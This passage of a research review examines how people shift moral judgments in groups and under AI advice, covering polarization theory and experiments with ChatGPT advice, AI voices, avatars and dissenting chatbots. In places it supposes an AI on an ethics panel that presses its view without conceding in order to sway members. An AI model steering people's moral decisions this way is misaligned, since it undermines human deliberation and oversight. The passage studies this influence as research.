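The numbers could stand for what members say or for what they believe. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, describes each person as having a fixed, private innate opinion and an expressed opinion that changes. Members who move from 20 to 58 would then be complying, since they still privately believe 20. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) instead treats the starting opinion as a prejudice, formed by the person's past, that continues to affect their opinion as it changes, so a move to 58 could be a real change of mind. The equation is the same in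 both cases, so a good fit to what people say in a meeting would not show whether they believe it.

The formula also leaves out reasons. An AI that makes an excellent case for the first patient has the same effect as one that only repeats "100" if members give them the same weight. The model also can't represent growing distrust, because the weights stay constant and can't be negative. A member who notices that the AI concedes nothing may stop listening to it or shift away from its position, much as some of Mugny's readers did with dogmatic minorities.

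The last column of the table assumes that discussion goes on indefinitely, but committees have deadlines. Suppose members with a susceptibility of 0.9 decide by majority vote, and each votes for the first patient if their opinion is above 50. The panel then chooses the second patient after five rounds and the first after eight, so a six-point difference in the members' opinions reverses the decision.

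### Why discussion can push a group further

When group members give one another equal weight, averaging brings their opinions closer together but leaves the group's average unchanged. Discussion often moves that average further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarization. People inclined to take a risk tend to favour a greater risk after talking it over, and cautious people tend to become more cautious. Some mock juries have agreed on damages higher or lower than any juror had wanted beforehand, which no weighted average of the jurors' initial opinions could produce.

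Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur's persuasive-arguments theory attributes polarization to the content of what people say. According to the theory, each member comes to the discussion knowing only some of the relevant arguments. If most of the available arguments favour one side, most members will lean that way at first, and each will then hear new arguments for that side. The rival explanation, social comparison, is that people learn which way the others lean and move further in that direction to be well thought of. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone adequately explained polarization. Their critics Sanders and Baron held that comparison motivated people to shift and that arguments made the shift easier.

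*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 students, on a case where the explanations predict opposite results. Each group contained two subgroups that leaned in opposite directions. If people compare themselves mainly with those on their own side, the subgroups should move further apart. If people respond to arguments, the subgroups should move closer together, because each side hears reasons it hadn't considered. The gap shrank greatly, while the usual polarization was also present but relatively small. Simple averaging would close the gap too, so this result alone doesn't show that arguments were responsible. The gap shrank less on popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments already, which is better evidence that arguments played a role.

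*Novel argumentation and attitude change* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978) treated an argument's validity and its novelty as separate influences on polarization. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (Hinsz and Davis, 1984) found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness moved groups, and concluded that a version of the theory that only averages the arguments' strength is incomplete. The effect of number is significant for an AI participant because it can produce a dozen respectable arguments in the time a panel member needs to think of two.

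People may also polarise by repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating an attitude made it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

Like-minded groups hear fewer opposing arguments on moral questions too. In *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay‐Tsoory (2025) had 47 groups of four discuss ten dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Members rated each dilemma privately before and after a discussion of up to 140 seconds. When all four members had started on the same side, only 28% of discussions included arguments for both sides, compared with 65% when they had started divided. Private ratings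 also became more extreme in the like-minded groups relative to the divided ones, though part of that difference may come from divided groups moving toward the middle.

### The utilitarian shift in human groups

Polarization can move a group toward either side of a moral question, depending on where the group starts. But the groups that Keshmirian studied shifted toward utilitarian answers. Their members rated each rule-breaking decision from 1 ("not acceptable at all") to 7 ("totally acceptable"). In one scenario, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany because publishing it would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs.

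In the face-to-face experiment, members' first private ratings of the scenarios they later discussed averaged 3.99 on a seven-point scale, and the ratings they agreed on as a group averaged 4.25. Keshmirian then repeated the experiment over Zoom with 70 people in 15 groups, and the average rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 together. A shift of about a quarter of a point could reverse the decision of a closely divided committee, but not of most others.

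The group ratings stayed below those of the most utilitarian member, whose ratings averaged 4.76 in the first experiment and 4.78 in the second. Averaging could therefore produce the shift if the more utilitarian members' ratings counted for more. Persuasive-arguments theory fits less well, because people who had heard better arguments for the utilitarian side should have kept their new opinion, but in the face-to-face groups they did not. The Zoom result is less clear, because the second private ratings averaged 4.01 and did not differ significantly from either the first ratings or the group's.

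The average of members' private ratings can stay the same even when individuals change their minds, because they may move in opposite directions. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, members' private ratings of moral dilemmas were much closer together after deliberation.

Keshmirian also used the Zoom experiment to test whether lower stress explains the shift. Participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage, and even less after the second private stage. If lower stress explained the shift, they would have been most utilitarian in that last stage, but they were not. Their anxiety may have fallen because the dilemmas had become familiar.

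Responsibility may also matter, though its effect is hard to predict. Keshmirian suggests that groups dilute it, which would make a harsh choice easier. Yet in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the Japanese students gave fewer utilitarian answers after discussion and became less willing to be responsible for harming one person. They exchanged opinions without having to agree on an answer, so each was still solely responsible for her own choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the adults in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* decided together, paid particular attention to accountability, and still chose to act less often than they did alone.

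An AI that argues from outcomes may thus reinforce a shift that some human groups would make anyway. In other groups, it would push against the effect of discussion. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that language models also make this shift when they discuss dilemmas among themselves.

### An AI that keeps arguing and never yields

The models differ on which of the AI's abilities would move the ethics panel. In the averaging models, the AI moves the panel by keeping its own position fixed. Eight arguments for the first patient have no more effect than one unless they lead members to give the AI more weight. The panel keeps moving toward the AI's position as the discussion continues, and the members end up agreeing with it if they are fully susceptible to influence, or stop part of the way if they are less so.

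According to persuasive-arguments theory, the AI's refusal to concede doesn't matter. Its eight reasons should move the members toward the first patient if they find the reasons sound and had not considered them, even if the panel began by leaning the other way. Once the AI runs out of new reasons, it should have no further effect. If polarization comes mainly from social comparison, a panel that leans toward the second patient might instead move further from the AI's position, provided that the members compare themselves with one another and not with the AI.

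Under majority rule, firmness and arguments matter only if they change how someone votes, and one changed vote can change the outcome only when the panel is closely divided. If the AI has a vote, it counts the same whether the AI argues or not.

Experimenters could separate the first two predictions by comparing an AI that gives eight different arguments with one that restates a single argument eight times, where neither AI changes its position. Averaging predicts that both will move a panel equally far, as long as members give them equal weight, while persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the varied arguments will move it much further. The experimenters would also have to record what the humans say, because Brauer and colleagues' results suggest that members may strengthen their own views by repeating the AI's one argument to each other, even if they hear nothing new.

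## Do people move their moral judgments toward an AI's as they do toward other people's?

In the averaging models, an AI participant's influence depends on how much weight members give its opinion. The models don't specify that weight, but experiments can compare it with the weight people give another person's opinion. Most of these experiments study individuals who read a single piece of advice. The advice usually moves them about as far when they think it came from an AI as when they think it came from a person, even though they say they trust the AI less. When people speak in turn, they also influence what others are willing to say aloud, and an AI seems to have much less of this influence.

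### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Much of this research uses two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

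For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, in varying words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers kept three of each and ran an online experiment in which each participant read one of the six answers and then judged one of two such dilemmas. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others read the same text attributed to a "moral advisor".

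The advice moved judgments on both dilemmas and reversed the majority's view on the bridge dilemma. When ChatGPT was named as the source, 63% of those who read advice in favour of pushing the stranger thought it was right to do so, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it.

Participants didn't notice how much the advice had affected them. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have judged the same way without it, 80% said yes. But the judgments they said they would have made without the advice still depended on which advice they had read, in most conditions as strongly as their actual judgments did. That would not have happened if they had been right about themselves. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have made the same judgment without the advice. Asking panel members is therefore a poor way to find out whether the AI swayed them.

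These results come from 767 of the 1,851 US residents whom Krügel and colleagues recruited. They excluded anyone who could not correctly say afterwards who had given the advice and which side it took. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results, but the findings describe only people who had taken in the advice. If the other 59% had not moved at all, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points across everyone recruited.

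The timing of the questions could also have inflated the effect. Participants answered them after making their judgment, and someone who rejected the advice might have misremembered it as agreeing with her. The analysis would then have excluded her but kept people who had followed the advice. Members of an ethics panel who spend half an hour discussing an AI's recommendation would presumably remember it, so inattention matters less for them. But the possible bias in who remained in the analysis makes the true size of the effect uncertain for such panels too.

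### Advice without an argument

ChatGPT's arguments may have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this explanation with the bridge dilemma. They took one answer for the sacrifice and one against it, and made a second version of each that kept only the recommendation. After similar exclusions, 1,269 people remained.

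| Experiment and named source | Thought pushing right, advised to push | Thought pushing right, advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| 2023, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| 2025, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| 2025, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| 2025, moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| 2025, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument had no detectable effect on whether they followed it, whoever they thought had given it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, so they welcome any recommendation that lets them stop thinking about the dilemma, and then justify having accepted it. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than people who thought the identical text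 came from a moral advisor. The researchers take this as a sign that people were justifying their choice after the fact. Another possible explanation is that people expected little from a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised.

People may well discount an AI's moral advice slightly. In all three of the table's comparisons, the gap between the two kinds of advice is smaller for ChatGPT: 38 points versus 55, 43 versus 57, and 54 versus 59. The researchers found no significant difference between the sources, though the first comparison came close (p = 0.054).

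### Which judgments did not move

Neither experiment included people who judged without advice, so the results can't show which piece of advice changed people's judgments. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included such a group in Japan. Of 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Ikeda gave another 1,814 people advice on one of several questions, which included the two dilemmas. GPT-4 wrote the advice, but Ikeda attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human expert.

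Advice from either source moved answers to the switch dilemma in the direction it recommended, but had no detectable effect on answers to the bridge dilemma. Ikeda tentatively suggests that logical advice does little to change a judgment based on strong negative emotion. But Krügel's American participants moved most on the bridge dilemma, so emotion can't be the whole explanation. The advice was worded differently in the two studies, and Japanese participants may have been less willing to set aside their aversion to pushing someone. Ikeda also analysed every response, including those from people who had barely read the advice, but that would have weakened the measured effect on both dilemmas.

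More generally, advice may work best where opinion is divided. Without advice, Ikeda's participants split evenly over the switch and leaned heavily against pushing. An ethics panel split three to two over which patient to treat looks more like the switch case, although its members probably hold their views more firmly than people who have just read a trolley problem.

Ikeda also looked at who is most open to influence. A tendency to worry about making wrong decisions predicted it, but trust in AI did not. However, Ikeda counted people as influenced if their answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice, and Krügel's first experiment showed that people are bad at judging what they would have answered. Anxious decision-makers may just be more willing to admit that advice affected them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports two preregistered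 studies of language models' influence on moral inclinations, but they did not examine which individuals were most susceptible.

### Newer models and everyday dilemmas

Krügel and colleagues noted in their second paper that ChatGPT now recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice. Their findings about ChatGPT are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments with other advice have produced similar results.

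In some of these studies, people give their own judgment before the AI disagrees. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked younger and older adults to judge two dilemmas, including the switch, and then showed them ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite view. More than 30% reversed their judgment on each dilemma. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that people's decisions became much less stable when advice opposed them, and that AI and human advice had comparable effects across four studies. So an AI can move people who have already taken a position, as most panel members have by the time they vote.

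Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read GPT-4o's advice on six such dilemmas. Some believed that ChatGPT had written the advice, while others believed that the author was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

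The second study tested whether an AI's record affects how much its advice sways people. Each of 490 people first answered a dilemma, then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants then saw advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from AdviceAI and was equally sensible in both conditions. This advice moved people just as much when the chatbot had given useless answers a few minutes earlier. After this one reasonable answer, the useless version's average quality rating rose from −33 to about zero on a scale from −50 to 50.

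In the second study, answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, counting changes in either direction. Landes and colleagues had chosen the study's two dilemmas because the advice had worked on them in the first study, so answers to a typical dilemma would probably change less.

In their third study, the AI gave good reasons, absurd reasons, or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, which agrees with Krügel's second experiment. Absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive, so people were evidently reading the justifications closely enough to reject a ridiculous one. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI's answers one at a time and defer to those that seem good enough.

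These experiments used older models. Landes and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models argue considerably better. If arguments add as little as these results suggest, that improvement may not matter much for one-off advice. It could matter more in a conversation, where a group member can object and the AI has to respond.

### One AI voice and six people

In the comparisons so far, the human was only a name attached to a text. Venerina and colleagues instead used Asch's method to compare an AI with a human majority. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups of about 41, one of them a control, and gave them 18 dilemmas related to the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can rescue five children only by breaking a window and knocking a man off the ledge outside. In 12 of the dilemmas, participants heard a verdict that contradicted the one people usually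 give.

In the human condition, each participant joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answer, and spoke after four of them had answered. In the two AI conditions, participants heard a robotic voice and believed that an autonomous system was judging the dilemmas alongside them, but someone on the research team was playing recordings. The voice gave reasons for its verdicts in one AI condition and only the verdicts in the other. All participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form.

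| Source of the contrary verdicts | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI voice with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI voice without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from the human majority on the index (d = 0.22, a small difference). The AI that gave no reasons had clearly less effect than either.

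As the last column shows, more than half of what people in the human group said aloud did not match what they wrote down moments later, which means much of their agreement was compliance. With the AIs, people said and wrote nearly the same thing. One participant who heard the bare AI explained why he felt no pressure: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

Venerina and colleagues go further and conclude that people who heard the AI's reasons had changed their minds. The matching answers don't establish that, because a person who ignored the AI would also give the same answer aloud and in writing. The bare AI, which had the least influence, produced the closest match. The match does suggest that any influence the AI had would persist in a secret ballot, while much of the human majority's influence would not.

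The conformity index is harder to trust. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" answers, with a smaller distance counted as more conformity. They also say the predicted answers came from the control group. But they wrote the script to contradict the control group, so a participant who stayed close to the control group's answers had resisted the script. If the index was calculated as described, the results would mean that the bare AI had the most influence and the six people had the least.

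They probably measured the distance from the scripted answers and described it wrongly. The interviews fit that interpretation, since people who heard the AI give no reasons tended to dismiss it as insufficiently trained, while those who heard reasons often treated it as knowledgeable about ethics. Even if so, the analysis compares only the three experimental groups, so it doesn't show how far any of them moved from the judgments people make alone. Venerina and colleagues also don't specify whether the index uses the spoken or the private answers. The human group's two sets of answers were so far apart that the majority's effect could be large or small depending on which set was used.

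They also wrongly treat the lack of a significant difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority as a sign that the two were equivalent. Given the spread of scores and the size of the groups, the majority's true lead could be as large as 0.3 points on the index, which is about the gap between the AI with reasons and the AI without.

The comparison was also uneven because six confederates gave only predetermined answers, whereas a single AI gave arguments. Asch found that a single person contradicting a student had almost no effect, so it would be remarkable if one AI really had as much influence as six people. To find out whether participants were swayed by the AI itself or by its arguments, the experimenters would have needed to test one person giving the same arguments.

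It's also unclear whether the voice pushed people toward deontological judgments or away from them. The scripted answers are deontological according to the description of the method, but the sample justification is that an option "preserves more lives". According to the discussion, the AI drew Russians away from their usual deontological judgments. The direction matters for the comparison with people because Bostyn and Roets found conformity only to deontological majorities.

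Recordings also can't answer questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about an AI that does. Venerina and colleagues never contacted participants again, so they didn't test their suggestion that the AI's influence may outlast the session. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 53 people, reports shifts in moral ratings that grew over two weeks.

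Their finding that reasons help conflicts with the much larger experiments by Krügel and by Landes. The settings may explain the difference. Participants in those experiments each read one recommendation on a dilemma and had little cause to doubt it. Venerina's participants heard a machine give one odd verdict after another. When it gave no reasons, they could easily conclude that it was malfunctioning and dismiss it, as people dismissed the minority in Mugny's illusion experiment. Reasons may have helped by making the verdicts look deliberate. If so, an AI on an ethics panel would most need to give reasons when it disagreed with everyone else.

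### Avatars with different labels

The second study in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, by Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, removed the imbalance between one voice and six by seating every participant with three avatars at a table in virtual reality. The researchers told some of the 138 British students that other students were controlling the avatars, and told the rest that engineers were testing three new algorithms. The avatars behaved identically in both cases. Each judged a character in a short story by displaying the word "good" or "bad", always the opposite of the answer the participant had given privately at least two weeks before.

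Participants switched to the avatars' verdict 30% of the time when they believed the avatars were people and 26% when they believed the avatars were AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from switching nine percentage points more often for people to switching one point more often for AI.

Both figures probably overstate conformity. No control group answered twice without pressure, and the researchers had picked stories about fairly ambiguous behaviour, on which people might easily change their minds anyway. The researchers reply that moral judgments are fairly stable over a week or so, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. But if good-or-bad answers were only that stable and split about evenly, 15% to 20% would change without any pressure. Their significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare the number of people who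 switched from "good" to "bad" with the number who switched the other way. In the earlier study with real people, the test found no significant difference for a story about a disloyal cheerleader, even though 56 of 103 participants changed their verdict.

Spontaneous changes should have affected both avatar groups equally, so the comparison between the labels is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Still, a word on a virtual whiteboard is a weak form of social contact. The 43% that the researchers recorded with real people in a room fits the idea that physical presence adds pressure, but it came from a separate experiment with Polish students, so the difference from the avatar results may have other causes. The avatar study also ended in March 2020, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

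### A teammate of three months

In all of these experiments, people met the AI for the first time. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) instead studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months in a command-and-control course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

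At the end, each cadet chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about six million total deaths, sacrificing all the civilians would result in about four million, and the other options fell in between. The assistant then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, and the cadet answered again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet gave a last answer.

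After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30, 28 changed their answer again after the second recommendation. By the end, about two thirds of all the cadets held their original choice, and nearly a third had become more protective of civilians than at the start.

With groups this small, the near-identical percentages could easily hide a difference of 20 points. Tossell and colleagues also didn't include cadets who had only just met their assistant, so the results can't show whether three months together increased its influence. And because cadets in both conditions got the advice in writing, the robot's physical presence may have mattered little at that point.

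Every cadet who changed their judgment the second time moved toward protecting civilians, and many of them were returning to their first view. The second change therefore doesn't show that cadets would follow any advice. Moscovici's minorities lost nearly all their influence when they wavered, but the assistant's contradiction may have done no harm because many cadets already wanted to follow its second recommendation. The assistant always gave its recommendations in the same order, so nobody knows whether advice to sacrifice civilians would have worked as well if it had come second.

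### Distrust that does not prevent influence

Several cadets with a robot expressed doubts about it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another wrote that the assistant was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Such distrust is common. In four preregistered studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to disagree with it in future, according to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*.

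Poor advice doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 187 people, including scholars and clergy, assessed answers to dilemmas from the *New York Times* ethics column. They rated GPT-4's advice as no less useful than the columnist's, and 57% preferred it when they had to choose.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) tested 6,896 people in 12 countries and found that they trusted human advisors more but still tended to move their judgments toward the AI's advice. Landes and colleagues found the same in Britain. Krügel's participants considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than a human advisor but did not follow its advice significantly less.

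Trust and influence can differ like this because a trust rating concerns the advisor in general, including future cases in which it might go wrong. Someone considering a particular recommendation can judge it by whether it seems reasonable, and may hardly think about its source. Wolff found that people who considered the advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions, though they may have called it helpful because they had followed it.

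Distrust could still matter a great deal outside these experiments. Participants received an AI's advice and could not avoid reading it, but a hospital panel can choose not to ask for it. Its members can also refuse to let the AI speak first, or check its claims more carefully than they would check a colleague's. A trust rating may predict those choices even if it doesn't predict how far one recommendation moves a reader. The cadet who distrusted a computer's morals wrote that in a private survey. On a panel, the same person could say it aloud before the others had made up their minds, and they would then weigh a colleague's opinion of the AI along with the AI's opinion of the case.

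## Can a consistent AI dissenter do what a consistent human minority does?

An AI on a panel may disagree with everyone else, and the other members can see that it is alone. Moscovici's experiments suggest that people in that position can sometimes change what others privately believe if they don't waver. Researchers have looked for the same effect with AI dissenters and found little sign of it on questions of value. They have somewhat better evidence that an AI dissenter, like the human allies in Asch's experiments, makes it easier for someone else to disagree with the majority.

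### One person and three chatbots

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put 127 people from Britain and the United States into group chats, each with three AI agents running on GPT-4o. Each person discussed one value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and one factual claim, such as that koalas belong to the bear family. They rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of four rounds of messages.

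The agents took sides according to the participant's first rating. In the majority condition, all three argued against the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent argued against the participant in every round while the other two supported the participant. The spreading-minority condition began the same way, but one of the two supporters changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

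| Question and condition | Average distance from first rating | Net movement | Switched sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, majority | 11 points | 4 toward the opposing side | 12.2% |
| Value, minority | 11 points | 2 away from it | 9.3% |
| Value, spreading minority | 11 points | 5 away from it | 9.3% |
| Factual, majority | 31 points | 12 toward the opposing side | 46.3% |
| Factual, minority | 24 points | 13 toward it | 25.6% |
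| Factual, spreading minority | 18 points | 3 toward it | 37.2% |

The figures in points are averages over the four later ratings and follow from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model.

On the value questions, the arrangement of the agents made almost no difference. Only five of the 41 people who faced united opposition ever switched sides, as did four of the 43 in each of the other conditions.

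On the factual questions, the united majority of agents moved people furthest, and its lead over the lone dissenter was statistically significant after the third and fourth rounds. The differences in how many people switched sides were not significant (p = 0.14). But not all of the movement was toward the agents. If the average person in the majority condition moved 31 points in total and 12 points on balance, about 22 points of movement went toward the agents and 10 went away from them. The same calculation for the lone dissenter gives about 18 toward and 5 away. So more than half of the extra movement that the majority caused was away from the agents, from people who hardened their original views. Lee and Lee note this mixed response, and some participants told them that the agents' perfect agreement looked scripted.

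The 12 and 13 points probably overstate the agents' influence. Lee and Lee had no condition in which people rated the same statement five times without agents. Someone who starts near one end of a scale has much more room to move toward the other, so even careless changes would tend to count as movement toward the opposing side. Some people may also have changed their ratings because they remembered during the task that koalas are marsupials.

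### Was any of it conversion?

Lee and Lee suggest, based partly on how participants' opinions shifted, that the lone dissenter may have started something like conversion in some of them. On the factual questions, 14 of the 43 people who faced the lone dissenter consistently moved toward its side, compared with 10 of the 41 who faced three opponents. A difference of four people could easily be chance. On the value questions, where Moscovici's theory would matter most for an ethics panel, six people in each condition moved this way.

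The participants' reports don't support the theory either. In a questionnaire, they reported whether their real belief had changed and whether social pressure had made them give answers they did not believe. Neither score differed significantly between the conditions. Across all conditions, people reported much more change of belief than compliance (averages of 4.6 and 2.2), which fits the finding in Venerina's experiment that people feel little pressure from an AI. But self-reports are weak evidence in both directions, since most of Krügel's participants denied an influence that had clearly affected them.

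Participants also rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy and useful than those in the majority condition. Lee and Lee sometimes describe these higher ratings as earned by the dissenter. However, each score was an average over all three agents, two of which had agreed with the participant. Scored separately, the dissenter rated slightly lower than the other two, though not significantly. Participants may have given higher ratings simply because most of the agents agreed with them.

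The written comments support the conversion account best. One participant said the dissenting agent had forced them to reconsider, and another was persuaded because it "quoted exact years and definitions". *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that some people dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter more independent. These people seem to have reconsidered the question, as Moscovici predicted. But exact years and definitions, which can settle whether a koala is a bear, can't settle which of two patients has the better claim to a treatment.

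The experiment leaves the question largely open for moral issues. Lee and Lee chose value topics on which people were unlikely to hold extreme opinions, such as tipping and online meetings. Someone who is unmoved by three chatbots' views on tipping might respond quite differently on euthanasia, either because the arguments seem worth more thought or because their convictions are stronger. Each chat had only one human, so no participant had to consider what colleagues would think. Lee and Lee did not contact participants later, when conversion is supposed to appear. The dissenting agent was consistent in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether its consistency mattered.

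### Persistence and growing support

A different experiment did vary how firmly AI agents held their position. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people and agents described the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners over 40 rounds. In groups that were one-third agents, the experimenters told the agents to keep their own wording in one version and to adopt more of their partners' wording in another.

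The persistent agents left the group with 9.6% less agreement than agents with neither instruction, but they had more influence on the content of the final descriptions. The ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. The accommodating agents did not significantly change the level of agreement, and their ratio fell to 0.34. On an ethics panel, a persistent AI might leave the members more divided while getting more of them to think about the case in the AI's terms, for instance as a matter of survival rates. That is a guess from a task with no moral content, and the agents made up a third of the group, which is a good deal more than one dissenter.

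A minority can also gain influence when others see it win converts. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that people were more easily persuaded when a second AI agent in the conversation was persuaded first. Lee and Lee found no similar effect in the ratings from their spreading-minority condition, in which agents changed sides to join the minority. This condition was identical to the minority condition for the first two rounds, so if the changes of side had been persuasive, participants' opinions in the two conditions should have diverged from the third round onward. They did not, although one participant said, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something."

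On factual questions, people in the spreading-minority condition did end up more confident than those who faced a steady lone dissenter (g = 0.77, a fairly large difference). But a statistically nonsignificant gap of 0.59 had already appeared after the second round, before any agent had changed sides, so most of the final gap may not be due to the agents' conversions. Some participants found the sudden changes of side confusing or suspicious. They had reason to, because agents built on the same model are not independent of one another, as *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out.

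### Persuading people and freeing them to speak

An AI dissenter can change a group member's mind or encourage a member to voice a view she already held, and the two effects look the same in the minutes. Suppose that four members of the ethics panel speak for the first patient, the fifth privately favours the second but says nothing, and the AI then argues for the second. Whether one of the four changes her mind or the fifth says what she thought all along, the panel now has one human speaking for the second patient.

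In *Advocatus DiaBOTli*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Ballot tested whether an AI can weaken a human majority's influence in this way. In an online experiment, 94 people worked on either social or analytical tasks while confederates formed a majority. An AI agent sided with the majority for some participants and dissented for others. People conformed less when the AI dissented, a medium-sized effect. The effect did not depend on people's attitudes toward AI, although Ballot had expected it to. Similarly, in the advice experiments, people who distrusted AI still followed its advice.

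The AI's dissent reduced conformity about equally on social and analytical tasks, but it improved people's accuracy more on the social ones. Ballot infers that an AI can break a majority's influence on any kind of task, but that whether it can win people over to its own answer may depend on the subject. Both kinds of task had correct answers, so the experiment does not show whether an AI could win people over on moral questions.

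The size of the ally effect is also uncertain. Ballot compared a dissenting AI with one that agreed with the majority, and the agreeing AI may have made the majority more convincing, which could explain part of the gap. Adding a third group with no AI would separate the two effects.

To distinguish persuading people from freeing them to disagree, we need a dissenter whose own answer nobody adopts, like Asch's ally whose answer was even further off than the majority's. On the ethics panel, this would be an AI that proposes drawing lots, which nobody on the panel favours. If the fifth member then speaks up for the second patient, the AI has spared her from being the first to disagree but has not persuaded her of anything.

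### A junior among three seniors

Ballot's majority consisted of confederates. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead had 96 Koreans talk among themselves in 24 online groups of four to choose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. Three members of each group played seniors and one played a junior, who believed the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus. The researchers told the seniors to value stability and the junior to make a bold choice, so the junior was usually a minority of one at the start.

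Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI read the discussion and posted a gentle counterargument to the majority after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own opinion alongside its other counterarguments. Everyone knew the messages came from an AI, but only the junior knew that some had a human author.

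| Juniors' average rating, 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also rephrases the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. One participant was relieved not to be "the only one who stood out from the group". Yet these juniors wrote no more than they did without the AI, averaging 535 characters compared with 578.

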